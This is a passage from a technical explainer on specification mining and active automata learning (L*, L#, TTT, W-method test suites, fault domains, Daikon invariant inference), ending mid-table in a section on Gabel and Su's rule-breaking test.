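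Knowledge of the system is a better source of bias. In a car alarm example, von Berg and Aichernig prevent the learner from merging two states if the car is locked in only one of them, or if its door is open in only one. A tester who knows that the cash machine counts wrong PINs could add a similar constraint.

### When common behavior is not correct

Miners that remove rare transitions or tolerate violations also assume that common behavior is correct. This assumption is reasonable when mistakes are rare and unrelated, such as when one programmer forgets to release a lock on an unusual path, but it fails when most programs make the same mistake.

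X11 has a guideline that programs should avoid a particular call while responding to the user, because the call makes them wait for a reply from the display server. Ammons found that 42 of the 72 programs broke it. A miner that based its rules on majority behavior would have classified the slow practice as normal. Ammons could classify it as an error because the guideline already existed, and wrote the specification to describe what programs must not do.

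The 42 programs also did not provide independent evidence, because many of them used the same library, Motif. The program with the most violations broke the guideline 2,995 times, mostly because of poor code in Motif. One mistake in a shared library can appear in the traces of dozens of programs, so counting programs can exaggerate the evidence that the behavior is intended.

Common behavior can also be mere habit. Many of Gabel and Su's false rules came from code that sets up windows and buttons. Programmers tend to write this code in the same order, and some tools generate it automatically, but nothing requires that order.

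Rare behavior may be correct. In the first X11 experiment, the traces were too few for automatic pruning, so an expert decided which of the 27 learned states to keep. Ammons and colleagues then compared these decisions with the likelihoods the pruning tool had calculated. The expert had kept states with likelihoods of 5%, 6% and 9% but discarded others with 13% and 20%, so no single cutoff could have reproduced those choices.

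Even when the common behavior is the intended behavior, assuming so can remove what a tester most needs to see. Von Berg and Aichernig simulated a faulty car alarm that fails, one time in ten, to register that someone has closed the door of a locked car. They gave 200 random traces to several learners. One learner, which they had designed to tolerate wrongly recorded outputs, returned a perfect model of an alarm without the fault. This is the right result for someone who wants to know how the alarm should work, but a tester who read only the model would conclude that the alarm was sound. To find the fault, the tester would have to search the traces for those that the model does not accept.

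## How does active automata learning question a black box?

The recorded uses of the cash machine could not show whether it keeps a card after the third wrong PIN, but a tester who can operate the machine can find out by entering three wrong PINs. Active automata learning automates such experiments and builds a state machine from the outputs. It also avoids the obstacle in Gold's theorem, because the learner can try a forbidden sequence and record the refusal.

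In *Model Learning*, Vaandrager (2017) traces the problem to 1956, when Edward Moore posed it and proved that it is inherently exponential. In 1987, Dana Angluin showed that a polynomial number of queries is enough if the learner can also find out whether a finished model is correct. The most efficient algorithms in use still follow her approach, known as L*.

### Mealy machines and the two kinds of query

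The learned model is usually a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states Q with a starting state q₀, finite sets of inputs I and outputs O, and two functions. For every state and input, the transition function δ gives the next state and the output function λ gives one output. Two Mealy machines are equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every input sequence.

As an example, take a session on a file server that accepts three inputs: login, read and logout. The server should deny reads when the user is logged out, but a fault makes every read succeed once the user has logged out twice. Logging in while already logged in gives an error and changes nothing, and so does logging out while logged out. The tester knows only the names of the three inputs. The actual behavior is this machine, with each cell showing the output and the next state:

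| State | login | read | logout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: logged out, no logouts yet | ok → B | denied → A | error → A |
| B: logged in, no logouts yet | error → B | data → B | ok → C |
| C: logged out once | ok → D | denied → C | error → C |
| D: logged in again | error → D | data → D | ok → E |
| E: logged out twice or more | ok → D | data → E | error → E |

State D covers logged-in users who have logged out either once or twice. Both get the same outputs for any given sequence of later actions, so the model doesn't need a sixth state for users who have logged out twice.

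In an output query, which older papers call a membership query, the learner resets the system, runs one input sequence and records the outputs. The learner uses an equivalence query to ask whether its current model, called the hypothesis, is equivalent to the system. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, an input sequence on which the two differ.

Angluin assumed a teacher who knows the system and can answer both kinds of query. With a real black box, the tester can get outputs by running the system, but nobody can answer the equivalence queries. Instead, a conformance testing tool runs a finite set of input sequences, which may find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

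### L* on the faulty session

L* keeps its observations in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, an input sequence that brings the system to some state. Each column belongs to a suffix, an input sequence to run from that state. Each cell holds the last output the system gives when the suffix is run after the prefix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states. If their rows are equal, L* treats them as leading to the same state until it finds evidence otherwise.

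The upper part of the table contains the prefixes that L* has chosen to represent states. The lower part contains each of these prefixes extended by one input, which shows where the transitions lead. At the start, the upper part contains only the empty sequence, and the suffixes are the three single inputs:

| Prefix | login | read | logout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ok | denied | error |
| *login* | error | data | ok |
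| *read* | ok | denied | error |
| *logout* | ok | denied | error |

The rows in italics form the lower part. Before L* can build a hypothesis machine from the table, the table must be closed, meaning that every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that the hypothesis lacks. The row for "login" has no match, so L* moves it to the upper part and adds its three extensions. The rows for "login, login" and "login, read" equal the row for "login", and the row for "login, logout" equals the one for the empty sequence, so the table is now closed.

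The table must also be consistent. If two prefixes in the upper part have equal rows, extending both by the same input must give equal rows. Otherwise one state would have two different successors for the same input. Here the two upper rows differ, so the condition holds automatically.

L* then turns each distinct upper row into a state, with the row of the empty sequence as the starting state. It takes each state's outputs from the single-input columns. To find where an input leads, L* adds the input to the state's prefix and looks up the row of the extended prefix. The resulting model has two states, logged out and logged in, and reads succeed only when logged in. Filling the 21 cells takes 15 runs, because each run also shows the outputs for the shorter sequences it begins with.

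This first hypothesis is the machine the designers intended, but it does not describe the system correctly. The testing tool can discover this only by reading in state E. The shortest sequence that does so is "login, logout, login, logout, read", which is the only one of the 243 possible sequences of five inputs that exposes the difference. The hypothesis predicts "denied", but the system returns data.

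L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table and fills in the new cells. The table stays closed but is no longer consistent. The prefixes "login" and "login, logout, login" have equal rows, yet after one more logout a read fails in the first case and succeeds in the second. L* therefore adds the suffix "logout, read", which separates state B from state D.

This exposes another inconsistency. The empty sequence and "login, logout" have equal rows, but a login leads from one to B and from the other to D. L* adds the suffix "login, logout, read", and now all five states have different rows:

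| State | Prefix | login | read | logout | logout, read | login, logout, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (empty) | ok | denied | error | denied | denied |
| B | login | error | data | ok | denied | denied |
| C | login, logout | ok | denied | error | denied | data |
| D | login, logout, login | error | data | ok | data | data |
| E | login, logout, login, logout | ok | data | error | data | data |

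The table is closed and consistent, and the machine L* builds from it is equivalent to the system. This machine is also further from the intended behavior than the first hypothesis was, because L* reproduces the successful read in state E like any other output.

### The number of queries

The final table has 19 rows and 95 cells, many of them needed only because L* added every prefix of the counterexample. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that adding one well-chosen suffix is enough. Their method replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the inputs the hypothesis uses to reach the same state, then checks whether the system still contradicts the prediction. In the two-state hypothesis, "login, logout" leads back to the start, so the learner can drop those two inputs and run only "login, logout, read". The system now denies the read, as predicted. The state after "login, logout"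 must therefore differ from the starting state, and the suffix "login, logout, read" distinguishes them. With this one extra column, the learner finds all five states using 64 cells.

For a system with n states and k inputs, where the longest counterexample has m inputs, the best algorithms need on the order of

kn² + n log m

output queries. The first term arises because the machine has kn transitions, and the learner may have to compare the target of each with up to n known states. The second arises because fewer than n counterexamples can occur, and a binary search through each takes about log m queries. Doubling the number of inputs therefore roughly doubles the work, while doubling the number of states quadruples it.

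These figures cover only building hypotheses. Vaandrager calls this part easy and says the bottleneck is checking them, because the number of test sequences can grow exponentially with the number of states missing from the hypothesis. In 2017 he put the practical limit at about 100 inputs.

### Mappers, resets and unreliable answers

The learner uses abstract inputs such as "login", but a real server needs a message with a user name, a password and various technical fields. A mapper is a program between the learner and the system that translates abstract inputs into real messages and real responses into abstract outputs. For the file server, it would fill in the details of a test account, store the session token that the server returns, attach it to later messages, and replace any returned file with the output "data".

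Cho and colleagues used a mapper to learn the protocols through which criminals control botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Chalupar and colleagues also had to build a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. They learned a four-state model of the reader.

A person usually has to write the mapper, often in several attempts, and needs to know the message format to do so. A tester without any documentation therefore has to work out the format before learning can start. The mapper's design also limits what the model can describe. If the mapper always logs in with the same account, the model won't show how two users affect each other.

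A good mapper keeps the input alphabet small, and Vaandrager describes two other ways to do this. One is to learn models for small subsets of the inputs and use them to find counterexamples when learning with larger subsets. The other is to merge inputs that normally occur together into a single action and split them later.

Every output query must also start from the same state, so the tester needs a reliable reset. Opening a new session is enough if the file server counts logouts per session. If the server stores the count with the account, the count carries over into new sessions. The one-input query "read" would then return "denied" at first, but data once other queries had logged the account out twice. To avoid such inconsistent answers, the tester would have to create a fresh account for each query or restore a saved copy of the server.

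Contradictory answers can also come from the connection. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues note in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) that many network protocols are deterministic in theory but not in practice, for example because of lost packets. One wrong answer in the table can make a single state look like two. A common remedy is to run each query several times and keep the most frequent answer. If packet loss independently spoils one answer in twenty, the majority of three runs is still wrong for about seven queries in a thousand.

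Majority voting can also remove a real fault, such as the car alarm's occasional failure to register a closed door. A learner can instead build a model that allows more than one answer to the same input. von Berg and Aichernig define an "observably nondeterministic" machine as one in which an input may produce several outputs, but the state, input and output together determine the next state. A probabilistic machine also records how often each output occurs, so it could show how often the alarm misses a closed door. AALpy supports both types, but Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues consider the available learners for nondeterministic systems inefficient or dependent on assumptions about the kind of nondeterminism.

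### Asking fewer questions

L* fills every cell of its table, although it needs the outputs only to tell states apart. Kearns and Vazirani replaced the table with a decision tree, in which each output determines the next question. The TTT algorithm of Isberner and colleagues combines this tree with Rivest and Schapire's treatment of counterexamples and shortens the long suffixes that long counterexamples produce.

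TTT usually goes through more intermediate hypotheses than L*, and each needs testing. A fair comparison therefore counts all the input symbols sent to the system during both learning and testing. J. Moerman and A. Fedotov did this on many protocols, controllers and circuits, and found that TTT used on average 3.9 times fewer symbols than L*.

Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, introduced L# ("L sharp"), which looks for differences between states instead of evidence that they are equal. It stores all observations in a tree and calls two states "apart" if the same input sequence has produced different outputs from them. A set called the basis contains states that are all apart from one another, and the frontier contains the states one step beyond them. The algorithm then applies four rules:

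1. If nobody has tried some input from a basis state, run it.
2. If a frontier state is apart from every basis state, it is new, so add it to the basis.
3. If a frontier state could still be either of two basis states, run a sequence that separates those two.
4. If every frontier state matches exactly one basis state, build a hypothesis and test it.

Suppose L# has already identified the session's logged-in and logged-out states. A read distinguishes them, so L# needs only one more read to identify the state after "login, read", whereas L* fills three table cells. But L# depends on testing earlier than L* does. After its first three queries, its hypothesis would be a machine with a single state, in which every read fails, and it would need a counterexample to show that logging in makes a difference.

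*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026), which implements L# in the proof assistant Agda, gives L# the same bound of kn² + n log m. In the original experiments, L# was competitive with earlier algorithms. Its main advantage has been that it is easy to extend, and two papers from 2026 extend it by adding information about the system.

### Starting from earlier models

Adaptive learning reuses models of similar systems. A tester who has learned the five-state model of the file server can give it to the learner for the next release. The learner can then check early whether "login, logout, login, logout, read" still returns data, instead of waiting for a test to find that sequence by chance.

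Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues tested this idea on 596 implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The implementations had only 22 different state machines among them. For each implementation, the method first runs a few input sequences that distinguish the known models from one another. If one model fits, the method tests it further. It learns a new model only if no known model fits or if that model fails the further tests.

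Starting with 11 of the 22 models, the method used 3.5 million symbols, including resets, and assigned a wrong model to 0.7% of the implementations. L#, which learned each implementation from scratch, used 14.2 million symbols and produced a wrong model for 32.9%. The 11 starting models gave the method an advantage. But in another experiment, where both methods started without any models, its error rate was still below 9%, compared with 75.9% for L#.

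Much of this saving comes from avoiding learning, since the method had to learn a model for only 27% of the TLS implementations. When it did learn, adaptive learning saved less, with plain L# needing on average 25.6% more learning symbols than its adaptive version. The improvement in accuracy may matter more. Kruger and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner makes fewer mistakes because it checks whether states from known models also exist in the new system. A tester with a single, unusual legacy application may have no known models to start from.

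### Skipping inputs that lead to errors

Many systems reject most inputs in most states, but learners normally try them all. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) study systems in which every output after the first error is also an error, as when a server has closed the connection. Their basic version of L# stops each query at the first error. More advanced versions also receive a "reference" describing which sequences avoid errors, and can skip inputs that the reference rules out.

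A perfect reference can greatly reduce the number of symbols a learner needs. The largest test model described a component of a lithography system, a machine used to make computer chips, and had 115 states. With a perfect reference, the learner needed 8,368 symbols on average. Plain L# had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of one million symbols, and the version that only stopped at errors had found 73. But the researchers extracted the perfect reference from the model that the algorithm was supposed to learn, and they say that nobody could realistically obtain one for this system.

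Without documentation, a tester would probably have to derive the reference from logs. Kruger, Junges and Rot simulated this for TLS by applying state merging to 10,000 random traces. The algorithm that assumed the reference was right about errors learned a wrong model in 87.1% of runs. Another version, which used the reference only for hints about what to try, always learned the correct model, but it usually took about as much effort as learning without a reference.

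A reference based on what the system should do can hide faults from the learner. Suppose a denied read ended the file server's session for good, and the tester told the learner that reading while logged out always fails. The learner would then stop the sequence "login, logout, login, logout" just before the read that would expose the fault. References that the researchers wrote by hand from the TLS standard reduced the work of learning without causing errors, but they were deliberately cautious about which inputs to rule out.

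### The sizes reached in practice

Most published models are small. Aarts and colleagues learned models of bank cards from several European countries using 855 to 1,696 queries per card, including tests, and each model had four to eight states. The TLS models in the error-awareness experiments have 6 to 16 states and 8 to 11 inputs. In the fingerprinting experiments, models of SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, have 17 to 66 states. The models are this small partly because the mappers hide most of the detail in real messages.

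*Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* (Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues, 2015) describes learning a model of the Engine Status Manager, a component of Océ printers and copiers. The component has 77 inputs, and the learned model has 3,410 states. Radboud University's benchmark entry for the model, *Engine State Manager of Oce Printer*, lists 78 inputs and 265,980 transitions. Learning the model took around 60 million queries, or about 225 per transition. That is far below the worst case, since kn² alone, for k inputs and n states, comes to about 895 million.

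The learning tool, LearnLib, built hypotheses effectively, but finding counterexamples was hard. For some hypotheses, none of the existing testing methods that Smeenk and colleagues tried could find one, so they adapted an algorithm by Lee and Yannakakis that chooses each test input based on the outputs so far. This let them verify which state the system was in with an average of three test queries. They also built a second model directly from the software and showed that it was equivalent to the learned one. This is unusually strong evidence that the learned model is complete, but it required access to the software's internals.

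How long learning takes depends mostly on how fast the system responds. At a hundredth of a second per query, 60 million queries take about a week, and at one second they take almost two years. Connecting to a Bluetooth device and waiting for its packets is slow, and having a robot press keys is slower. Testers can save time by running several copies of the system in parallel. They can also save a state and return to it without repeating the inputs that led there, which made learning 1.7 times faster in experiments by Henrix. Even so, Kruger, Junges and Rot consider it often infeasible to learn a complete model of a large real system within a day.

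## How much behavior can stay hidden from a learned model?

L* corrected its two-state model of the file server only because a test happened to read a file after the second logout. Without that test, the tester would have kept a model that lacked the fault. Any learned model carries this risk, because no finite set of tests can show that it is complete. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose the longest test has N inputs. Another machine could match the model for the first N inputs after a reset and differ from then on. It would pass every test without being equivalent to the model.

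This other machine still has finitely many states, since it needs only a counter that stops at N. Real software contains such counters. A trial license may expire after 30 sessions, and a 16-bit request number returns to zero after 65,536 requests. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because the other machine gives the same answers as the model, so the tester would run the same tests on both. Unlike Gold's theorem, which limits learners that only watch permitted sequences, this limit applies even to a tester who chooses every input and always gets a consistent answer.

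### The combination lock

The machine in this proof may be much larger than the model, but a small machine's behavior can also stay hidden for a long time. Edward Moore gave the example of a combination lock in 1956. Suppose a lock has ten keys and a six-digit code. It outputs "closed" after every key press except the one that completes the code, and a wrong key returns it to the start. It has seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far (zero to five) and one for "open". Until someone enters the whole code, its outputs are the same as those of a one-state machine that always outputs "closed".

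On a lock with a six-digit code, a failed attempt rules out only the code just tried, so a tester who resets the lock after each attempt may need a million attempts. A seventh digit would add one state to the lock and raise the number to ten million.

Angluin's polynomial bound is consistent with this, because her learner gets counterexamples from a teacher. A tester without a teacher has to find the code by trial. Once someone reveals the code, the best algorithms need on the order of 500 output queries to build the seven-state model.

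### Assuming a limit on the number of states

A tester can get a guarantee by making an assumption about the system. The classic example is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed independently in the 1970s. It assumes that the system has at most k more states than the model. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe its test suite as a combination of three sets:

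P · I^(≤k+1) · W

P contains an access sequence for each state of the model, I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and W contains enough sequences to tell any two of the model's states apart. Each test joins one sequence from each set. The suite is "complete", which means that any system that meets the assumption and passes all the tests is equivalent to the model on every input sequence.

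Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, proved this by examining how well short input sequences separate the system's states. If the model has n states and the system passes the tests, the W sequences sort the system's states into at least n groups. If any group still contains states that behave differently, each additional input allowed before W splits off at least one more group. With at most k extra states, k inputs are therefore enough to put every state in its own group. The method uses the one remaining input to try each transition.

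For the two-state session model, P contains the empty sequence and "login", and W contains only "read". With k = 1, the suite has 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) × 1 = 26 sequences.

| k | Sequences in the suite | After removing duplicates | Finds the two-logout fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 22 | No |
| 2 | 80 | 67 | Yes |
| 3 | 242 | 202 | Yes |

The shortest sequence that exposes the fault is "login, logout, login, logout, read". It consists of the access sequence "login", three middle inputs and the final "read", so it first appears at k = 2. The guarantee starts only at k = 3, because the server has five states and the model has two. A tester who stops at k = 1 sees every test pass, keeps a wrong model, and cannot tell from the results that the assumption was false.

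Chow left the choice of k to human judgment. He applied the method with pencil and paper to three designs, each time assuming that the correct version had no extra states. Even so, a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module needed only 48, which exposed a subtle error that a suite covering every branch could have missed. Chow was testing designs against what people wanted, so a person had to work out the right response to each sequence. In automata learning, the system supplies the responses. This makes a large suite practical, but the suite only checks the model against the system.

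Raising k by one multiplies the size of the suite by roughly the number of inputs. For the Océ printer component, with its 3,410 states and 77 inputs, the suite would have about 20 million tests for k = 1 and 1.6 billion for k = 2, even if a single sequence could tell all the states apart. At a hundredth of a second per test, the larger suite would take six months.

A small k is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If the file server kept three such variables that the two-state model lacks, it could have 16 states. The tester would then need k = 14, which means 43 million sequences for a system with three inputs.

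### Assuming a limit on distance

A "fault domain" is the set of machines for which a test suite is guaranteed to expose any difference from the model. For the W-method, this set has traditionally been all machines with at most k more states than the model. Vaandrager and Melse instead include machines in which every state is at most k inputs from a state that one of the model's access sequences reaches. For a learned model of a FreeBSD server's TCP connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs, the traditional fault domain with k = 2 contains machines with up to 57 states. The new one includes some with as many as 9,309.

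The W-method already produces suites that satisfy the new guarantee, so testers get the wider coverage without running more tests. The same is true of several related methods, but not of some newer ones that need fewer tests. Vaandrager and Melse give a counterexample for one of the newer methods, using a two-state turnstile that lets a person through after a coin. The method generates five tests, which are complete for machines with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the access sequences, passes all five tests. The sequence "coin, push, coin, push" would expose the fault. The suite includes "push, coin, push, coin, push", but the initial push leads the faulty machine along a different path.

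A limit on distance is more plausible than a limit on size if a bug creates many extra states close to normal use, but it doesn't help when the extra states form a chain. At k = 1, the 26 session tests now cover some machines with up to seven states. The faulty server has only five, but the tests still miss the state in which unauthorized reads succeed because it is three inputs beyond "login". In the combination lock, the open state is six inputs from the start.

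Kocsis and colleagues relax a different restriction of the original W-method, which applies only to deterministic machines. They extend it to non-deterministic machines, in which the same input can lead to several states, and to machines whose transitions carry numerical weights.

### What random tests can establish

Angluin proposed a statistical guarantee. As Vaandrager explains, the tester draws input sequences at random from a fixed distribution and compares the system's outputs with the model's predictions. If the model were wrong on a fraction ε of sequences, n independent tests would all agree with probability

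(1 − ε)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests, so about 300 tests without a disagreement support 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests at the same confidence. A learner that tests several hypotheses needs somewhat more tests for each, because every round gives a wrong model another chance to pass by luck. The calculation does not depend on the number of states.

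But the error rate applies only to sequences drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the tester chooses uniformly among the 243 possible sequences of five session inputs. Only one exposes the two-logout fault, so the two-state model's error rate is about 0.4%, which is below 1% as claimed, and 299 random tests would all pass about 29% of the time. In an office where people log in and out of the same session all day, though, most sessions could reach the fault.

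Rare triggers make the problem worse. A tester who tries 300 random codes on the combination lock will almost certainly conclude that it never opens. That conclusion is wrong for only one random code in a million, but a burglar who knows the code can open the lock every time. Vaandrager calls Angluin's result elegant but unrealistic for systems that respond to their surroundings, because those surroundings determine the inputs and may change. He suggests using system logs as a starting point for a realistic distribution of inputs. That should work well for everyday behavior, but logs contain few of the unusual sequences that an attacker would look for.

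### Behavior outside the input alphabet

All these guarantees cover only sequences of inputs the learner can try. Chow's theorem explicitly assumes that the model and the system have the same input alphabet. If the file server also accepts an undocumented "delete" message, the session model could be perfect for login, read and logout and still omit "delete".

Behavior that depends on data values can stay hidden in the same way. A mapper that always sends the same password will never reveal that a master password opens every account. A third kind of hidden behavior depends on timing. A server may end a session after half an hour of inactivity, but a learner that sends its messages milliseconds apart will never trigger this timeout. Vaandrager and his coworkers had to leave out timing-based behavior and the resending of lost messages to describe TCP implementations as Mealy machines. In each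 of these cases, more tests over the same alphabet cannot reveal the missing behavior, no matter how large k is.

A larger alphabet can expose more hidden behavior, but only behavior triggered by inputs the tester has thought of, and the test suite grows quickly. With k = 3, the session suite grows from 242 sequences with three inputs to 682 with four and 22,222 with ten. Waiting can also be an input, but it makes testing slow. If "wait half an hour" becomes the fourth input, the suite for k = 2 contains 114 waits, which take 57 hours. The tester also has to guess the right interval, since these waits would not reveal that a server ends sessions after a full day.

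Kruger and colleagues stop each test at its first error, which makes larger alphabets more practical. In their toy version of TLS, this shortens a suite of seven tests from 18 inputs to 11. They prove that the shortened suite keeps its guarantee as long as errors are permanent. The guarantee does not cover a server that rejects a message and then wrongly resumes the session, so a tester who suspects such a fault needs the full-length tests.

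Register automata add a fixed number of memory cells, called registers, to a state machine, so that it can store a data value and compare it with later ones. In Vaandrager's example, a queue that holds up to two different values needs three states and two registers. If there were 1,000 possible values, an ordinary Mealy machine would need 1,000,001 states to describe the same queue. In 2017, learning tools for register automata could in practice handle little beyond checking whether two values were equal. Equality checks are enough to learn that a session token must match the one the server issued, but not that a withdrawal must not exceed the balance.

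Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use register automata that can also test which of two numbers is larger. One of their examples recognizes a rising market by storing the last low, the last high and the previous price. Such an automaton could check a withdrawal against a stored balance, but it could not calculate the new balance, because its registers can only copy values. Hong and colleagues' method for checking whether a small change to a sequence would alter whether the automaton accepts it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of registers. When they use such an automaton to approximate a neural network, their guarantee of agreement is again statistical and holds only for a chosen distribution of inputs.

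Analyzing a program's code can uncover triggers that black-box tests would almost never hit. Vaandrager suggests using code analysis to search for counterexamples, including through concolic testing, which runs a program on one input, records the condition that decided each branch, and then solves for an input that would take a different branch. If the lock's software compares the digits one by one, concolic testing could recover the combination in a few runs. It could also find an undocumented message or a master password. It would probably fail if the software stored only a cryptographic hash of the combination, since the tool would have to reverse the hash. It also requires the program and tools that can analyze it, which a tester of a remote service or a very old system may not have.

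A tester can also look for faults during learning instead of aiming for a complete model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* because they consider the assumptions behind a completeness guarantee typically unrealistic. Their method requires someone to first write a list of safety properties, which are rules about what must never happen. It checks every intermediate hypothesis against this list and tries any predicted violation on the system. On a difficult set of industrial benchmarks from 2019, it found 94% of the violations, even though the full models could not be learned. Where the full model could be learned, the method found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed by an approach that checked only the final model.

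## Do inferred specifications say what a system should do?

Even a perfect model of the file server would include the unauthorized read after two logouts. Whether such a model is a good specification depends on which of three standards is used to judge it. A rule agrees with the code if it is true of the program's actual behavior, and with intent if it is true of the intended behavior. A rule is useful for finding faults if its violations often lead a tester to something worth fixing.

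A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another. The bank's subtraction rule agrees with the code but not with the intent. A rule that a withdrawal never changes the account number agrees with both, but it is useless for finding faults if no programmer is likely to break it. Published results are generally best for agreement with code, worse for agreement with intent, and worst for usefulness. The size of the drop is uncertain because researchers used different tools, programs and kinds of rule for each measure.

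### Agreement with the code

Nimmer and Ernst measured a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.91 for Daikon, which are among the best results for any standard of comparison. An automatic checker verified 530 of the inferred rules and failed to verify 24. It also needed 55 rules that Daikon had not reported. Most of the 24 were true but the checker could not prove them, so precision may have been higher. However, the checker ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that a loop runs at most once, so its verification is not a full proof. Recall counts only the rules needed to show that no run-time errors occur, so a missing rule about refusing overdrafts would not have lowered it.

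The test suites also helped, because Nimmer and Ernst wrote two of the eleven themselves and added to eight others, often guided by rules that the checker could not verify. In one class for polynomials, every division test with negative coefficients used −1 as the numerator. Daikon reported this pattern as a rule, the checker could not verify it, and the researchers added tests with other values. The scores therefore show what Daikon can achieve when someone can read the code, run a checker and improve the tests, and a tester with only a log of past use should expect worse results.

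*Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, a companion paper from the same year, gives an idea of how much less. Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on three textbook classes with test suites of different quality. The weakest suites were little more than examples of how to call the class, while the best took about half an hour to write.

| Class | Example calls: precision / recall | Slightly enlarged suite | Thorough suite |
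|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sets | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Stack | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Queue | 0.37 / 0.44 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.75 |

The kind of test matters as well as the number. Nimmer and Ernst got good rules from system tests, which exercise a class as part of a larger program. Unit tests, which try boundary cases of one class in isolation, did worse because they make few calls and use the class in unusual ways. This suggests that recordings of real use should also produce good rules.

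The stack class also shows why a high score against the code is weak evidence of what the programmer intended. Its author apparently meant unused positions in the array to be empty, and the operations that remove an item clear them. The operation that empties the whole stack did not, so this rule was false of the code and Daikon correctly did not report it. Nimmer and Ernst noticed that the rule was missing only because they expected it. After they corrected the class, Daikon reported the rule.

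Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer compared inferred rules with rules that programmers had written, using programs in Eiffel, a language with built-in support for contracts. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) summarizes their result for large test suites as 40% to 100% of the inferred rules being correct, averaging 90%. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) cites the same comparison as showing that a third of inferred contracts are "incorrect or irrelevant". The two figures are compatible if many of the correct rules were irrelevant. The second figure is more informative for a tester who has to read the whole list.

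### Can people remove the wrong rules?

If a tool reports some wrong rules, a person could in principle delete them. Staats and colleagues tested whether people can identify the wrong rules, using 30 students at two South Korean universities. They ran Daikon on three Java classes (a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function) with 1,000 random tests each. Each student got a printout of one class with 84 to 127 inferred rules and had 35 or 60 minutes to mark each rule correct or incorrect. To determine which rules were correct, the researchers searched for violations of every rule with 100,000 random tests, then with a second test generator that ran for 24 hours, and finally by hand.

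On average, the students misclassified between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect rules and between 9.1% and 31.7% of the correct ones, depending on the class and the university. In the group with the worst result on incorrect rules, the stack had 55 correct rules and 30 incorrect ones. At that group's average rates, a student would keep 41 of the correct rules and about 18 of the incorrect ones. This would raise the precision of the list from 65% to only 70% and remove 14 correct rules.

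Staats and colleagues made these students' task easier by telling them to assume that the program was right, so the students only had to compare each rule with the code. The researchers also removed all preconditions, because a precondition expresses how the author meant a method to be used, which a tester cannot know.

Some students may have judged intent anyway. Most of them accepted one type of incorrect rule, that reading the top of the stack returns "null" exactly when the stack is empty. The code breaks this rule because the stack accepts null items. Staats and colleagues suggest that such rules match what people expect, though a rare case contradicts both. The author may have wanted such a rule to hold, as with the rule that a bank balance never falls below zero. If so, students who accepted it misjudged the code but not the author's intent.

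Staats and colleagues could not explain most of the other errors. Grades, programming experience, the length of a rule and the number of variables in it correlated only weakly with the results. The students who did best overall tended to get the hard rules right, so the errors were not just random guesses.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Nimmer and Ernst asked 41 programmers to annotate small Java classes with rules until a checker accepted both the rules and the code. Some started with Daikon's output, some used Houdini, another inference tool, and some worked without either. Nobody finished the queue class within the hour allowed. On the other two classes, 71% of attempts with a tool succeeded, compared with 36% of those without one. Inaccurate output from weak test suites did not slow people down, and most Daikon users said its wrong rules were easy to remove.

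The checker probably explains much of the difference, since it showed these programmers which rules it could not verify, while the students had only paper. The two studies also measured different things. The claim that removal was easy comes from interviews, whereas Staats and colleagues counted errors. The 41 programmers also had an average of almost 12 years of programming experience.

Even with a checker, people lost time on one wrong rule. In the weaker tests for the disjoint-sets class, which stores items in linked groups, every item happened to have a higher number than its parent. The textbook diagrams given to the programmers showed the same pattern, so some believed the rule and tried to prove it. A document from outside the recorded runs can thus show the same coincidental patterns as the runs. A checker of this kind also needs the source code.

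### Testing a rule by breaking it

To weed out ordering rules that reflect mere habit, Gabel and Su devised an automatic test. It starts from the idea that a real rule is one the program needs in order to work correctly. Given a mined rule that call A comes before call B, their tool does the following:

1. It runs the program's tests to check that they exercise the rule and that the program obeys it.
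2. It changes the program so that call A waits until after call B, disturbing as few other calls as possible.
3. It runs the tests again on the changed program.
4. If the tests still pass, it rejects the rule as unnecessary. If they fail after the program has reached call B, it keeps the rule as likely true.

In one example, a program always marked a file as archived before setting another attribute. Reversing the two calls made no difference, so the tool rejected the rule that one must come before the other. In another, a program that generates Java bytecode (the compiled form of Java programs) had to load an object before calling its constructor. Reversing those calls caused no immediate crash, but the tool kept the rule because the program produced invalid bytecode and a much later test failed.

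Gabel and Su applied the test to 7,848 rules mined from ten Java programs:

| Result of trying to break the rule | Number of rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found no way to break it | 963 | Rejected |
| The program failed before reaching call B | 1,845 | Rejected |
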